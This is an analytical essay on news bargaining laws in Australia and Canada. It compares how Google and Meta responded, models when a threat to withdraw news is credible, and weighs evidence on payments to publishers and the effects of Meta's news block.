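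The platforms' contracts with publishers were one obstacle to designation. Several publishers told the Treasury's reviewers that existing deals contained clauses ending them if the minister designated the platform. A decision meant to help SBS could therefore have cost other publishers the income from those deals, with no guarantee that arbitration would replace it. The companies had thus given the publishers they paid a reason to oppose designation. Some publishers wanted parliament to make such clauses void, but the reviewers saw no case for that yet.

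### Canada: Meta leaves and Google settles

Canada passed the Online News Act in June 2023, and both companies threatened to remove Canadian news links. Their threats were more alike than in Australia, where Google had threatened to withdraw Search altogether.

Meta began removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada in August 2023. In Australia it had blocked news while parliament was still debating the bill, when ministers could easily change it. In Canada the Act had already passed, so ministers could offer Meta only regulations or an exemption unless they went back to parliament. By November 2026 they had offered nothing Meta would accept.

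Google kept its news links. Later in 2023 it agreed to pay C$100 million a year, indexed to inflation, in return for a five-year exemption. *Canada's Online News Act Gets a Close Look* (Krichel, 2025) quotes Michael Geist, who thought Google wanted a comprehensive search engine and was "willing to pay something for that". Google also chose the Canadian Journalism Collective, a group of independent outlets, to distribute the money, although the collective has to follow the government's rules on how to share it.

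Krichel compares Google's C$100 million with an estimate, made before the Act passed, that the law would bring in C$329.2 million a year. Google's payment is about 30% of that. But Google and Meta were both expected to pay when the estimate was made. Much of the gap is money that Meta would have paid, so it overstates the discount Google obtained.

Google's larger gain was certainty, because it would pay one known sum instead of risking many separate arbitrations. The exemption also meant Google didn't have to accept that an arbitrator could set a price for links, which had been its main objection in Australia.

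### The four responses compared

Sims estimates that the Australian deals were worth A$250 million a year, of which Google paid about 70%. That implies roughly A$175 million a year from Google and A$75 million from Meta. These figures are estimates because the contracts are confidential, and earlier estimates of the total were closer to A$200 million.

| | Threat | What the company did | What the government conceded | Payment per year |
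|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google in Australia | Withdraw Search | Kept Search and signed 23 agreements | A lighter duty to give notice of algorithm changes, among other amendments; no designation | About A$175 million |
| Meta in Australia | Remove news | Removed news for eight days, then restored it and signed 13 agreements | Four further amendments; no designation | About A$75 million |
| Google in Canada | Remove news links | Kept the links and settled | A fixed payment, an exemption and more time to arrange it | C$100 million |
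| Meta in Canada | Remove news | Removed news from August 2023 | Nothing that ended the block by November 2026 | Nothing under the Act |

Google did not carry out its main threat in either country, and it paid in both. Meta blocked news in both countries, as it had threatened, and restored it only where the government changed the law. The next section covers why Google found it harder to leave.

Google appears to have paid more through private contracts in Australia, the smaller country, than it pays under a public settlement in Canada, since the two countries' dollars are worth roughly the same. The comparison is imperfect because the Australian money also bought content for News Showcase. Still, Canada's law imposed stricter duties and did not bring in more money. Google also knew by 2023 that Meta had stopped carrying news in Canada. The Canadian government still wanted to announce some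 money for publishers, so Meta's exit made it more anxious to keep Google.

Events in California followed a similar course in 2024. While legislators were considering a bill to make large platforms pay for distributing news, Google removed links to news sites for some users in the state as a test. It then agreed with the state government on a package of US$250 million over five years, and the bill did not go ahead. Some journalists objected because the package also included money for an AI "accelerator", and they already saw AI as a threat to their jobs. The package comes to US$50 million a year, about two-thirds of what Google pays in Canada, which has about as many people as California. Google is based in California, so the case also shows that a company can use the threat of withdrawal against a government in its home country.

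### Did the threat of designation work?

Supporters of the Australian Code believe it succeeded because the minister never had to use it. Frydenberg said in February 2021 that "none of these deals would be happening" without the Code. Nine told the Treasury much the same, and Guardian Australia said the Code had brought meaningful talks with the platforms for the first time in years. The Treasury's reviewers agreed that the companies were highly unlikely to have made the deals otherwise. They added that the vague test for designation might have helped, because a company unsure how many deals were enough had reason to sign a few extra. Sims, in *Making tech giants pay for news was a success the first time*, also counts the law as an achievement.

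The timing supports them. Google had long resisted paying for news in Search, but it signed with Seven two days before the House voted. It kept signing deals after the law passed. In May 2022, while the Treasury was reviewing the Code, Google agreed to support 24 small publishers represented by the Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic organisation.

The critics reply that the companies chose their own terms. They decided which publishers to pay and which product the money was for, and they kept the price secret. InnovationAus reported that the last-minute changes had let both companies escape designation. The payments were also far below what publishers had asked for. The New Daily (2021), which called Google's deal with Seven something of a backdown, noted that the head of News Corp in Australia had wanted A$1 billion a year. Even Sims's estimate of A$250 million is less than half of the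 A$600 million that Nine's chairman had suggested. Publishers' opening demands are a poor measure of fair value, though, because publishers had good reason to aim high.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because there is strong evidence both that the Code made the companies pay and that the companies controlled whom they paid and for what. The accounts disagree about whether the threat of designation still had any force after the first deals were signed. Meta's conduct is the best evidence on this question. The company stopped negotiating within months of the law's passage, refused publishers that plainly qualified, and suffered no penalty. In 2024 it declined to renew any of its deals. If the threat had still had force, it should have prevented at least some of this. Google kept signing deals, which suggests the threat did still have force, but this evidence is weaker because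 Google had more to fear from designation and may also have wanted to avoid a precedent abroad.

Canada's experience suggests why Australian ministers may have been wise to hesitate to designate Meta. Canada's Act applied automatically, without a minister's decision, and Meta responded by dropping news and paying nothing. In Australia, Meta paid perhaps A$75 million a year for three years under a threat of designation that ministers never carried out. If a minister had designated Meta in 2022 to help SBS, the company could have dropped news again, and the publishers it was already paying would probably have lost those payments.

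## When can a company credibly threaten to withdraw?

A threat to withdraw is credible if the company would do better by carrying it out than by giving in, which depends on its outside option. *Business-to-Business Negotiations with Outside Options* (Arve, Foros and Kind, 2023) analyses a media distributor, such as a cable company, that buys channels from a supplier and could replace one of them at a fixed cost. If the replacement costs too much, the threat to switch has no effect on the price. If it is cheap enough, the supplier must lower its price until the distributor does at least as well by buying as by switching. Where the supplier sells only one product, this limit alone determines the price, regardless of how strong either side is as a negotiator.

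A supplier can weaken a distributor's threat to drop a product by tying that product to another. If the distributor must carry a replaceable channel to get one it can't replace, dropping the first means losing both. The bargaining laws contained no such tie, so a platform could drop news and keep the rest of its business in the country.

### The withdrawal condition

Suppose carrying news adds v a year to a platform's profit in a country, compared with dropping news and keeping everything else. The law requires the platform to pay M a year if it carries news. Carrying news then adds only v − M, so the platform drops news when M exceeds v. If v is $40 million, the platform will pay at most $40 million a year, even if publishers need more or arbitrators consider a higher payment fair.

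A government can raise this limit by imposing a charge, L, on the platform and counting its payments to publishers towards that charge. A platform that drops news still owes the full L, so it compares v − M with −L and drops news only when M exceeds v + L. If v is $40 million and L is $30 million, the most the law can make the platform pay rises from $40 million to $70 million.

| Payment required (M) | Result of carrying news (v − M) | Choice if dropping news costs nothing more | Choice if dropping news leaves a charge of $30 million |
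|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | Gain of $10 million | Carry news | Carry news |
| $60 million | Loss of $20 million | Drop news | Carry news |
| $80 million | Loss of $40 million | Drop news | Drop news |

This calculation assumes that a platform has to pay M if it carries news. If it can instead carry news without signing deals and pay only the charge, it will refuse any deal above $30 million. The news stays up, but the platform pays $30 million instead of $70 million. The calculation also assumes that the company wants to stay in the country, because it could avoid the charge by closing its whole business there. Australia's 2026 levy is a real charge of this kind.

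### Sandrini and Somogyi's model

The condition above treats v as a fixed number. Sandrini and Somogyi, in *News media bargaining codes* (2026), instead derive what a platform gains from news from the choices of users, advertisers and publishers. Their model has a platform, which may be a social network or a search engine, a news site that stands for all publishers bargaining together, one advertiser and a population of users. They make four main assumptions:

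- An advertisement earns the advertiser more per view on the platform than on the news site, because the platform targets it better.
- Users value the platform's other content more than they value news, and they dislike advertisements.
- Users who never leave the platform still get part of the value of the news from headlines, extracts and AI summaries. This share, the zero-click value, runs from 0 to 1.
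- Each improvement in news quality costs the news site more than the last.

The platform or the government first announces a payment for each unit of extra news quality. The news site decides how much to invest, and then the site and the platform set their advertising prices. The advertiser chooses either the site or the platform, and users decide what to visit. With no payment, the platform always wins the advertiser. The news site expects this and invests nothing in extra quality.

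The platform may therefore choose to pay for better news. Better news attracts more users, who see more of the platform's advertisements, but it also makes the news site a stronger rival for advertising, which forces the platform to lower its own price. In the model, the platform volunteers a payment only if the zero-click value is above a threshold, which is 1 minus half the ratio of what an advertisement earns on the platform to what it earns on the news site. If the platform's advertisements are 1.5 times as effective as the news site's, the threshold is 0.25, and if they are more than twice as effective, the platform always volunteers something. Sandrini and Somogyi see Google News Showcase as a real example.

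As the rate of payment increases from zero, the platform's profit rises to a peak at the voluntary rate and then falls. When the value of news to users grows in proportion to its quality, the curve is symmetrical, so profit returns to its zero-payment level at exactly twice the voluntary rate. Above that rate the platform does better without news, so its threat to remove news is credible. At twice the voluntary rate, the news site also produces twice as much extra quality, so the total payment is four times the voluntary total. In a version where both the platform and the news site sell advertising, the voluntary rate is half the difference between their advertising revenues per user. If the platform earns 10 per user and the news site earns 4, the platform voluntarily pays a rate of 3 and removes news if the rate exceeds 6.

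The rate that would be best for society is always above the threshold, because the platform ignores most of the benefit that better news brings to readers, publishers and advertisers. A government that insisted on that rate would therefore get no payment. It can still improve on the voluntary outcome by setting a rate between the voluntary one and the threshold. It could also require platforms to carry news, which would work like the supplier's tie between two channels. Sandrini and Somogyi report that Australia was considering this option.

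The form of payment also matters. In the model, a lump sum does not improve quality, since the news site receives it whatever it produces. Canada's rule that publishers share Google's money by staff numbers is closer to the form of payment the model supports than the lump sums an Australian panel would award. But Google's total is fixed, so if every Canadian publisher hired more journalists, they would divide the same C$100 million among more people.

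In the model, better extracts and summaries in search results can also, surprisingly, leave users worse off. They are convenient, but once they are good enough, a visit to the news site is no longer worth the extra advertisements, and users stop going. The site then loses advertising income and cuts its investment, which harms users more than the added convenience helps them. It is unclear how close search engines are to this point in practice, but Sandrini and Somogyi cite a Swiss experiment in which 53% of people looking for news-related information on Google did not click on a news site.

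These results come from a model with one country and one round of bargaining, and Sandrini and Somogyi do not estimate its threshold in dollars. They also treat Google and Facebook as the same kind of platform, so the model alone can't explain why Google paid in Canada and Facebook withdrew news.

### The cost of setting a precedent

A company may refuse even a payment that would leave it better off. In an earlier version of the model, a compulsory payment could benefit everyone, including the platform, if the platform's advertisements were much more effective than the news site's. *News Media Bargaining Codes*, a set of slides by Sandrini and Somogyi (2023), suggests two reasons why Facebook would oppose such a deal. Accepting one regulation might lead to others, and other people whose content attracts users, such as celebrities, might demand payment too.

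Let P be the expected cost, outside the country, of agreeing to pay inside it. The company then drops news when M + P exceeds v + L. Suppose again that v is $40 million and there is no charge, and that the law requires a payment of $25 million. Within this country, the company gains $15 million by keeping news. But suppose similar laws elsewhere would cost it $100 million a year, and paying here makes those laws 20 percentage points more likely. P is then $20 million, so the company expects to lose $5 million by keeping news, and it drops news even though M is well below v. If there were also a charge of $30 million, the largest payment the company would accept would be $50 million, not $70 million.

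If other countries copy the law, the company could drop news there too, so each copy can cost it no more than news is worth to it in that country. Leaving can also set a bad precedent for the company if other governments respond with laws that are harder to escape. P is the difference between these effects, and it could be negative.

In 2023, it was reasonable for platforms to fear that other countries would copy news bargaining laws. *Paying for News* (Holder, Mateen and colleagues, 2023) lists Indonesia, New Zealand, South Africa and Switzerland among the countries that had considered similar laws, and describes bills in the US Congress and in California. The precedent a company sets also depends on what it agrees to. A publisher abroad can cite an arbitrator's price for a link as a benchmark, but can learn very little from a confidential contract for a separate product.

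### What is news worth to Google and Meta?

Estimates of v differ enormously, and most come from people with an interest in the answer. Google produced the most direct one. *EU 2025 Report on the value of news content* (Liu, 2025) describes Google's experiment in Belgium, Croatia, Denmark, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. From mid-November 2024 to the end of January 2025, Google removed the content of 13,409 European press sites from Search, Google News and Discover (its feed of suggested articles) for 1% of users, and compared them with another 1% who saw the usual results.

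The number of people using Search on a given day fell by 0.77%, but Search advertising revenue did not measurably change. Across all Google's properties, the estimated change in revenue was −0.03%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.49% to +0.43%. Discover lost 5.5% of its daily users and 2% of its revenue, but it contributes little to Google's total. Liu's explanation is that people who lost news results still came to Google for searches that advertisers pay for, such as shopping.

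In *Our experiment on the value of European news content* (2025), Liu, Google's director of economics, openly gives the reason for the experiment: reports during Google's negotiations under European copyright law had, he writes, vastly overestimated the value of news. The European Publishers Council (EPC) replied in *Google's news removal experiment* that Google's findings "align perfectly with its bargaining position". Maher's *Google news revenue research 'self serving', 'pure propaganda' say industry experts* (2025) reports that other publishers and consultants questioned the design.

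The experiment was randomised and followed a placebo run, and Google later reported that an outside firm, Coalfire, had confirmed the set-up and calculations. The more serious doubts are about what it measured. Google removed only European publishers, and Infobae, an Argentine news outlet, was among the sites that gained the most clicks, so some users read other news instead. The experiment also lasted only 11 weeks and affected 1% of users. If Google dropped news for a whole country, publishers would tell their readers, and a rival search engine could advertise that it still had the news.

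Holder and colleagues reached a very different result for the United States, estimating that Google owed publishers US$10–12 billion a year and Facebook US$1.9 billion. For Google, they combined its search advertising revenue with results from the Swiss experiment, in which people engaged far less with a version of the search engine that had no news. For Facebook, they used a survey to estimate the share of time people spent on news. They then assigned half of the resulting revenue to publishers. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, partly funded the work of two of the four researchers.

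There is no published experiment like Google's for Facebook. Meta has said that news makes up less than 3% of users' feeds worldwide, and it funded a report arguing that other content can replace news. Jean-Hugues Roy, a Canadian researcher, found that news accounted for 5.3% of interactions in a sample of Facebook data.

| Platform | Who made the estimate | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
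| Google, eight EU countries | Liu, for Google | Change in advertising revenue when European news disappears | No measurable change |
| Google Search, US | Holder and colleagues, partly funded by the Omidyar Network | Half of the revenue associated with news | US$10–12 billion a year, or 17.5% of search advertising revenue |
| Facebook, US | Holder and colleagues, with the same funding | Half of the revenue associated with news | US$1.9 billion a year, or 6.6% of advertising revenue |
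| Facebook, worldwide | Meta | Share of the feed that is news | Less than 3% |

The gap between the estimates for Google is far too large for sampling error to explain. At roughly the worst case in Google's interval, removing news would reduce Search revenue in the United States by half a percent, or about US$300 million a year. Holder and colleagues' figures imply that news-related revenue there is at least US$20 billion.

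The main reason is that the two teams measured different things. Suppose someone spends 50 minutes a day on Facebook, 10 of them on news. Holder and colleagues' method would associate a fifth of the advertising revenue with news. If Facebook removed the news and the person spent 9 of those 10 minutes on other posts, the company would lose only about a fiftieth of that revenue. The withdrawal condition depends on this smaller loss. The larger figure may still be relevant to what payment would be fair. Google uses a similar measure in Europe, where its payments to publishers depend partly on the advertising revenue from pages that show news previews, according to its *Providing more data about news results in the EU*.

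Holder and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that news was a "must-have" and that Facebook would pay for it rather than remove it permanently. By the time they published in November 2023, Meta had already removed news in Canada. They recognised that an experiment removing news would be the most direct test, but thought it impractical. They also acknowledged that any payment should be reduced by the value publishers gain from the platforms' traffic, but they could not reliably estimate that value for the United States. Their totals are therefore a poor guide to what a government could collect.

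Colangelo sees a contradiction in the case for bargaining laws, because supporters say both that platforms profit from news and that news is not essential to them. The ACCC's distinction between a single publisher and news as a whole resolves part of this contradiction, because Google could have power over each newspaper and still lose a lot if all of them disappeared. But if Google would lose little without any news, there is little gain to divide, and a law that allows platforms to drop news can't make them pay much.

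### Why Google settled and Meta left

Meta blocked news in Canada, as the condition predicts for a company with a low v. News was a small part of the feed, and other posts could replace it. M was uncertain, since neither the Act nor the regulations fixed a sum for Meta. P was probably high, because payment in a second country would have encouraged a third to demand it. Facebook use held up after the block, which suggests that Meta had judged v correctly.

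In Australia, Meta restored news after amendments that let it choose which publishers to pay and keep the prices secret. Those changes lowered both M and P. But news may also have been worth less to Meta in 2023 than in 2021, because it reportedly reduced the amount of news on Facebook. Either a fall in v or a rise in P would lead to the same decision, so we can't tell from Meta's conduct which mattered more.

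Google's conduct is harder to explain. If Liu's result applies to Canada, Google pays C$100 million a year there for content that brings it almost no advertising revenue. This may be because v includes more than a few weeks of revenue. A search engine that can't answer questions about current events is a worse product, and Google may have feared gradually losing users to a rival.

Google would also have found it difficult to remove all news. In the European experiment, it could not find every way the removed sites might appear, and about 3% of their appearances in Search remained. Canada's Act applies to any large platform that makes news available, so a similar failure there could have left Google without most of the news and still subject to the law. The settlement gave Google a known M and a lower P.

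Google's threat in Australia was much less credible than Meta's because Google threatened to withdraw all of Search, not just news. Suppose Search earned $500 million a year in a country, of which news accounted for $40 million. Removing news would save the company money if the law cost it more than $40 million a year, but withdrawing Search would do so only if the law cost more than $500 million, including the cost of other countries copying it. Google may have believed that uncapped payments for links around the world would cost that much. Once it could pay for News Showcase instead, it had no reason to give up Search.

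The Australian and Canadian governments had to judge these threats without knowing v, and the companies had good reason to understate it. Suppose officials think v is equally likely to be $10 million or $40 million. If they demand $40 million, they are equally likely to get it or lose the news, so they collect $20 million on average. If they demand $10 million, they always get it. The smaller demand is better if losing the news would cost publishers and readers more than $20 million. After Meta's exit, Canada had good reason to demand less from Google.

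## Who gained and who lost?

The value of news to a platform limits how much money a bargaining law can raise, but it does not determine which publishers get it. In Australia, Google and Meta chose which publishers to pay, one contract at a time. In Canada, a formula divides Google's money, and Meta pays nothing. Canadian publishers also lost most of their audience on Facebook and Instagram, so whether the Act left a publisher better off depends on both its share of Google's payment and how much it lost from Meta's withdrawal.

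### Which Australian publishers got deals

Google reported 60 agreements covering 183 mastheads, while the Australian Treasury counted 23 agreements in its 2022 review. The counts differ largely because Google listed many members of Country Press Australia, an association of regional newspapers, separately, while the Treasury counted the association once. Google named its partners but Meta did not, so the reviewers compiled Meta's list of 13 from publishers' submissions and an earlier ACCC list.

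| Type of business | Businesses with at least one deal | Deal with Google | Deal with Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 14 | 5 |
| Regional (Country Press Australia, counted once) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Meta paid most of the large companies and few of the small ones. News Corp, Nine, Seven, the public broadcaster ABC and Guardian Australia had deals with both Google and Meta. SBS and Southern Cross Austereo, a commercial broadcaster, had deals only with Google, as did The Conversation and eight other smaller entries on the list. One of those eight is the group of 24 publishers that the Minderoo Foundation represented.

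The list makes small publishers look more successful than they were, because it leaves out those that got nothing. The industry body for commercial radio told the reviewers that 90% of radio networks had failed to reach a deal with Google and 95% with Meta. A Chinese-language publisher, a health journalism site and several city guides also complained. Google replied that it had spent months talking to lifestyle publications and city guides, and that some had "commercially unreasonable expectations". Outsiders can't judge that claim without seeing the offers, and some publishers could hardly judge it either. The NZ Herald reported that some struggled to negotiate because they had little idea what they should be earning.

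Meta encouraged the publishers it turned down to apply for grants from its Australian News Fund instead. Early in 2022, more than 30 independent publishers stopped publishing for 24 hours in response to the fund's results, according to Mumbrella, an Australian media trade site. Several publishers told the Treasury that grants were no substitute for a commercial agreement.

Publishers without deals also fell behind their competitors. Many told the reviewers that rivals with deals now had an advantage in hiring staff and investing in technology. A small publisher could therefore be worse off because of the Code, even if its own revenue had not changed.

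### How much were the Australian deals worth?

Most published estimates put the deals' total value at A$200 million to A$250 million a year, but they probably rest on very little independent evidence. *‘Oh, yeah. It’s a big deal’* (Turvill, 2022) attributes the figure of more than A$200 million to Rod Sims of the ACCC. Another ACCC official gave the same figure, but said it came from "preliminary analysis" and that the regulator did not monitor what the deals were worth (Mumbrella, *ACCC estimates deals under News Media Bargaining Code total over $200m*). The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2022) repeated a reported figure of more than A$250 million, but added that nobody could put an accurate number on the deals. In 2025 the Australian Treasury cited the same range, including about A$70 million from Meta, and said strict non-disclosure clauses made it impossible to verify.

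Even less is known about individual companies. If Seven and Nine each got the A$30 million a year that the press reported, and Sims's later estimate is right, the two companies received about a third of what Google paid. There is no comparable figure for the ABC. News Corp's deal with Google was global, so even its total value would not show how much was for Australian news.

The NZ Herald reported that the largest deals were worth more than A$50 million a year, while smaller regional papers received up to A$62,000, according to someone who had seen their contracts. The larger sum is about 800 times the smaller one. A national group may employ hundreds of times as many journalists as a small paper and reach far more readers, so the small papers didn't necessarily get a bad price. A fair comparison would require the payment per journalist or per reader, but the contracts are secret.

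Company accounts offer some indirect evidence. After Nine signed its deals, half-year earnings at its publishing unit rose by about A$26.5 million, or 39%, to A$94.5 million. A contract worth A$30 million a year would bring in A$15 million in six months, more than half of that increase, and Nine also had a deal with Meta. The payments may therefore have had a large effect on the profits of one of the country's biggest media companies.

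### Did the money pay for journalists?

Some of the money from the deals went to journalism. The ABC had promised to spend its net revenue from them on regional reporting, and told the Treasury that it had filled 57 regional positions, including reporters in 19 places, 10 of which had not had one before. Guardian Australia's newsroom grew by more than 40 journalists. It said that the deals had not paid for all of them, but had given its managers the confidence to hire earlier than planned. Solstice Media, a small publisher, hired three journalists and expanded into Queensland. SBS and Nine also reported new staff but gave no numbers.

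The ABC's evidence is the most convincing, because it made its commitment in advance and could count the places that gained a reporter. The other accounts are harder to assess because they all come from publishers that wanted the payments to continue, and none shows how many people the publisher would have hired anyway. The reported figures also add up to only about 100 positions. If a journalist costs A$150,000 a year to employ, A$200 million would pay for more than 1,300. Many recipients gave no figures, so the number of hires is surely higher than 100, but nobody can say by how much.

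The Code doesn't require publishers to spend the money on journalism. The journalists' union and Meta were among those who argued for such a rule, or at least for public reporting of how publishers used the money. The Treasury disagreed, reasoning that the payments were a fair price for something of value, not a grant, and that if bargaining power were equal, no one would dictate how a business spent such income. A publisher might also do more for its newsroom in the long run by paying off debt.

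This follows from the theory behind the Code, but it fits badly with the ACCC's reason for intervening, which was that reporting benefits the public. If a publisher is allowed to use the money to increase its profits, the public may get none of that benefit, and confidentiality prevents the public from finding out.

The secrecy also suited many publishers with deals, which told the reviewers that the confidentiality clauses were commercially important to them. The Australian Treasury's *Government response to the News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code* (2023) supported all five of the review's recommendations, including one to consider giving the ACCC access to the contracts. More than a year later, the Treasury still could not verify the total. Without the contracts, nobody outside the deals can tell whether large publishers got a better rate than small ones, what share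 of the money was for News Showcase content, or whether any of the prices reflected what the news was worth.

### How Canada divides Google's money

Under the CRTC's exemption decision, Canada's formula counts staff as full-time equivalents, so two half-time reporters count as one employee. The Canadian Journalism Collective, which distributes the money, counted 2,000 hours of work a year as one full-time job in estimates it published in December 2024, as reported in MediaPost's *Google Sends Promised Funds To Canadian Journalism Collective*.

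| Type of outlet | Share of the C$100 million | Estimated payment per full-time journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers and online outlets | At least 63% | C$13,798 |
| Private and other broadcasters | At most 30% | C$6,806 |
| CBC/Radio-Canada | At most 7% | No estimate given |

Broadcasters get about half as much per journalist as other outlets because their share is capped at 30%. If they receive exactly C$30 million and newspapers and online outlets receive C$63 million, the estimates imply about 4,400 eligible staff at broadcasters and 4,600 elsewhere. Dividing the C$93 million equally among these staff would give every outlet about C$10,400 per journalist. The cap costs broadcasters about C$3,600 per journalist and gives newspapers about C$3,400 more. These figures ignore the collective's running costs.

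The estimates were lower than publishers had been led to expect. When Google chose the collective, a government official quoted on Slashdot said small print and online outlets could expect about C$17,000 per journalist. The total is fixed, so each additional eligible employee reduces the payment for the others.

Google had transferred the first C$100 million by early January 2025, according to rdnewsnow's *Google sends funds to journalism collective* (2025). By 23 April, the Canadian Journalism Collective (2025) had paid C$22.2 million of it to 108 news businesses. The number of recipients later passed 400, with payments ranging from a few hundred dollars for some community weeklies and college radio stations to millions for the CBC and Postmedia, a large newspaper chain. These figures come from *How Google's funding for Canadian news publishers is split*, published by the Reuters Institute,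 which receives some of its funding from Google. The Logic, a business news site with 26 staff, got C$170,000, and The Tyee, an online magazine with about 25, got C$128,000.

Some small newsrooms got nothing because of how they were organised. IndigiNews, an Indigenous news site, had recently separated from its parent company, and the money for its earlier work went to the parent. Its publisher, Eden Fineday, estimates it missed out on about C$55,000, more than a month's budget. The Rover, in Montreal, relied on freelancers and did not have the two full-time employees the rules require, so its two owners put themselves on the payroll at minimum wage in the hope of qualifying later. The collective was more flexible with The Conversation Canada, accepting that academics' interviews and fieldwork could count as original reporting.

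The largest payments go to the largest employers. Fineday objected that Postmedia had received C$4.2 million although an American hedge fund owned it. By October 2026 it had received a further C$10.2 million, about a tenth of one year's fund, according to *Postmedia Piggies Are Hogging The Funding Trough* (Mastracci, 2026), a critical article in the online magazine The Maple. David Skok, who runs The Logic, lobbied for the Act and thinks it helped publishers that had been left out of earlier private deals. But he says that the system favours big newsrooms over small ones, and that AI companies are now signing deals with large publishers in the same selective way.

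The collective also paid out 60% of the first year's money before verifying the applications, according to an independent auditor (Quintet (2026), in *Audit Reveals $60M in Google News Funds Paid Before Checks Were Done*). *News outlets received $60M under Online News Act* (Legree, 2026) reported that officials were trying to recover some of it by the end of October. Fast payment has some value to a small newspaper short of cash, and later payments have been slow. Outlets could not claim for their 2025 newsroom costs until October 2026, according to MagsBC's *Canadian Journalism Collective*. But each payment depends on how many hours of work an outlet reports, so an outlet that overstates its hours takes money from all the others. Australia's private contracts avoid this problem, but they also give an auditor nothing to check.

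### How much difference does C$100 million make?

Google's money is useful to a typical recipient but not enough to sustain it. Krichel reports that The Tyee gets about a quarter of its revenue from Google's payment, tax subsidies and a government programme through which it employs two reporters, and more than half from readers. The tax subsidy alone can be worth more than twice as much as Google's money. Canada's labour tax credit for journalism covers 35% of a salary up to C$85,000 until the end of 2026, or as much as C$29,750 per journalist, compared with C$13,798 from Google.

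The government has since increased its own spending. The November 2026 budget included about half a billion dollars in journalism tax credits, extended them to broadcasters and permanently doubled a programme that pays for local reporters. Geist (2026) argues in *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants* that Canada has largely given up on making platforms pay and has turned to taxpayers instead. Google's payments continue, but they now look like a supplement to public funding.

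Some publishers may have lost money overall. Before the Act, Google and Meta had private deals with selected Canadian outlets, and those deals have ended. Geist told Krichel that many media organisations "ended up with less than they had before". He may well be right about the outlets with the best deals, but the old contracts were secret, so his claim is as hard to check as the Australian totals. A McGill University report described by Krichel presents the change as an improvement, because published rules now stop platforms from choosing which outlets to favour. The two views are compatible, since a publisher the platforms used to favour could lose under the same rules that helped its competitors.

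### What happened after Meta blocked news?

Most of the research on Meta's block comes from the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a group at McGill and the University of Toronto. Canadian Heritage, the government department responsible for the Online News Act, partly funds the group's work.

*When journalism is turned off* (Parker, Park and colleagues, 2024), the group's first study, used Facebook posts from June to December 2023. The posts came from 987 news outlets, 183 pages of politicians, commentators and campaign groups, and 589 discussion groups about politics or local communities. It compared daily and weekly averages before and after 9 August, when the block took full effect. National outlets lost about 64% of their Facebook engagement (reactions, comments and shares), and local outlets lost about 85%. Almost half of the local outlets had stopped posting on Facebook by the end of September.

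Facebook's users barely changed their behaviour. The discussion groups had as many posts, and as many reactions per post, as before, and in a sample of 60 groups the number of people posting held steady. Some members avoided the block by sharing screenshots of articles. These posts rose from about 19 a week to 68, and in political groups they attracted as much total engagement as news links had before. The share of links that led to known misinformation sites fell from 2.8% to 1.4%, although the researchers had expected it to rise.

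These results support Meta's claim that it could drop news at little cost, especially because the researchers had picked groups that often shared news links, where any loss of users due to the block should have shown up first. However, the study measured posting and reacting, not the time people spent on Facebook or the advertising revenue they brought in. It would have missed people who read news without posting or reacting and then visited less often after the block.

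A year after the block, the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Old News, New Reality* (2024) extended the comparison to Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X. It compared 26 May to 19 June 2023 with the same dates in 2024. Canadian outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram and 43% across all five platforms. Monthly engagement had risen by 600,000 on the other three platforms but fallen by 8.2 million overall. Of 713 local outlets that had been active on social media, 212, or about 30%, were no longer posting on any of the five. Some of these outlets may still have been publishing in print or on their own websites.

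The fall of 85% mainly measures how thoroughly the block worked, because Canadians can't like or share a post that Meta doesn't show them. The fall of 43% is more informative, because it shows that most of the lost audience did not follow the outlets to other social media. In a survey of 1,463 adults for the same report, only 22% knew about the block, which helps to explain why so few had moved. The report also estimates that Canadians saw 11 million fewer news posts a day, but this figure is rougher because the researchers calculated it from the ratio of views to reactions among American users.

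Small communities seem to have lost the most. *The News Canadians Actually See* (Lavigne, Park and colleagues, 2026) tracked 856 news organisations and found that engagement fell by 89% in rural areas and medium-sized cities and by 48% in large cities between the six months before the block and the six months after it. Few outlets in small places had an alternative to Facebook. By 2025, fewer than 5% of rural outlets were on YouTube or TikTok, where they would have needed to make videos.

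But Meta was not the only cause. Three large owners of local newspapers were in financial trouble or changing hands during the same period, as Lavigne and colleagues acknowledge. News organisations also posted 55% less on X between January 2023 and December 2025, although X never blocked them. Facebook was already showing people less news, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025). The Tyee once got about 20% of its traffic from Facebook, but that share began to shrink in 2022 and had almost disappeared before the block.

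### Did publishers lose readers and revenue?

Engagement on social media is not the same as readership, since people can like a post without opening the article or read the article on the newspaper's own site. *Meta Restricted News in Canada One Year Ago*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, makes this objection and compares estimates of web traffic for June 2023 and June 2024. Visits fell by 6.7% at the CBC's site and 27.8% at the Toronto Star's, but rose by 12.3% at City News and 20.4% at the National Post. None of the falls it lists for individual outlets came close to 43%. The estimates come from a panel of internet users, since only the publishers have exact figures.

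*California’s Proposed News Link Tax Now Resembles Canada’s* (Harger, 2024) estimates that total visits to 100 leading Canadian outlets fell by about 10%, from 96.4 million in May 2023 to 86.4 million in September. Visits from Facebook fell from about 5 million to 264,500, which accounts for roughly half of the decline. Some of the rest may come from readers who forgot about an outlet once they stopped seeing it on Facebook, as Harger suggests, but ordinary seasonal changes may also have contributed. Harger worked for Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed California's similar bill.

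She also concluded that the average outlet would lose $156,000 a year in revenue and gain only $63,000 from Google's fund. That comparison is misleading because she divided the losses among 100 leading outlets but the fund among 1,500 applicants, most of them much smaller. Her figures imply that the 100 outlets would lose a total of $15.6 million a year, while the fund had C$95 million to distribute. Even if her values per visit are in US dollars, the fund is more than four times the loss. She did not count smaller outlets' losses or the private deals that had ended, but on this evidence Canadian publishers as a whole gained more from Google than they lost in revenue from Meta traffic.

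Individual publishers had very different experiences. The Logic had never relied on social media and barely noticed the block. IndigiNews spends C$16,000 to C$20,000 a year on Facebook and Instagram advertisements so that people can see its stories there. The head of Village Media, a chain of local news sites, said he would rather have "the Facebook traffic back" than Google's money. Other publishers told Patterson (2024), writing for a publishers' trade group, that their traffic and revenue had fallen.

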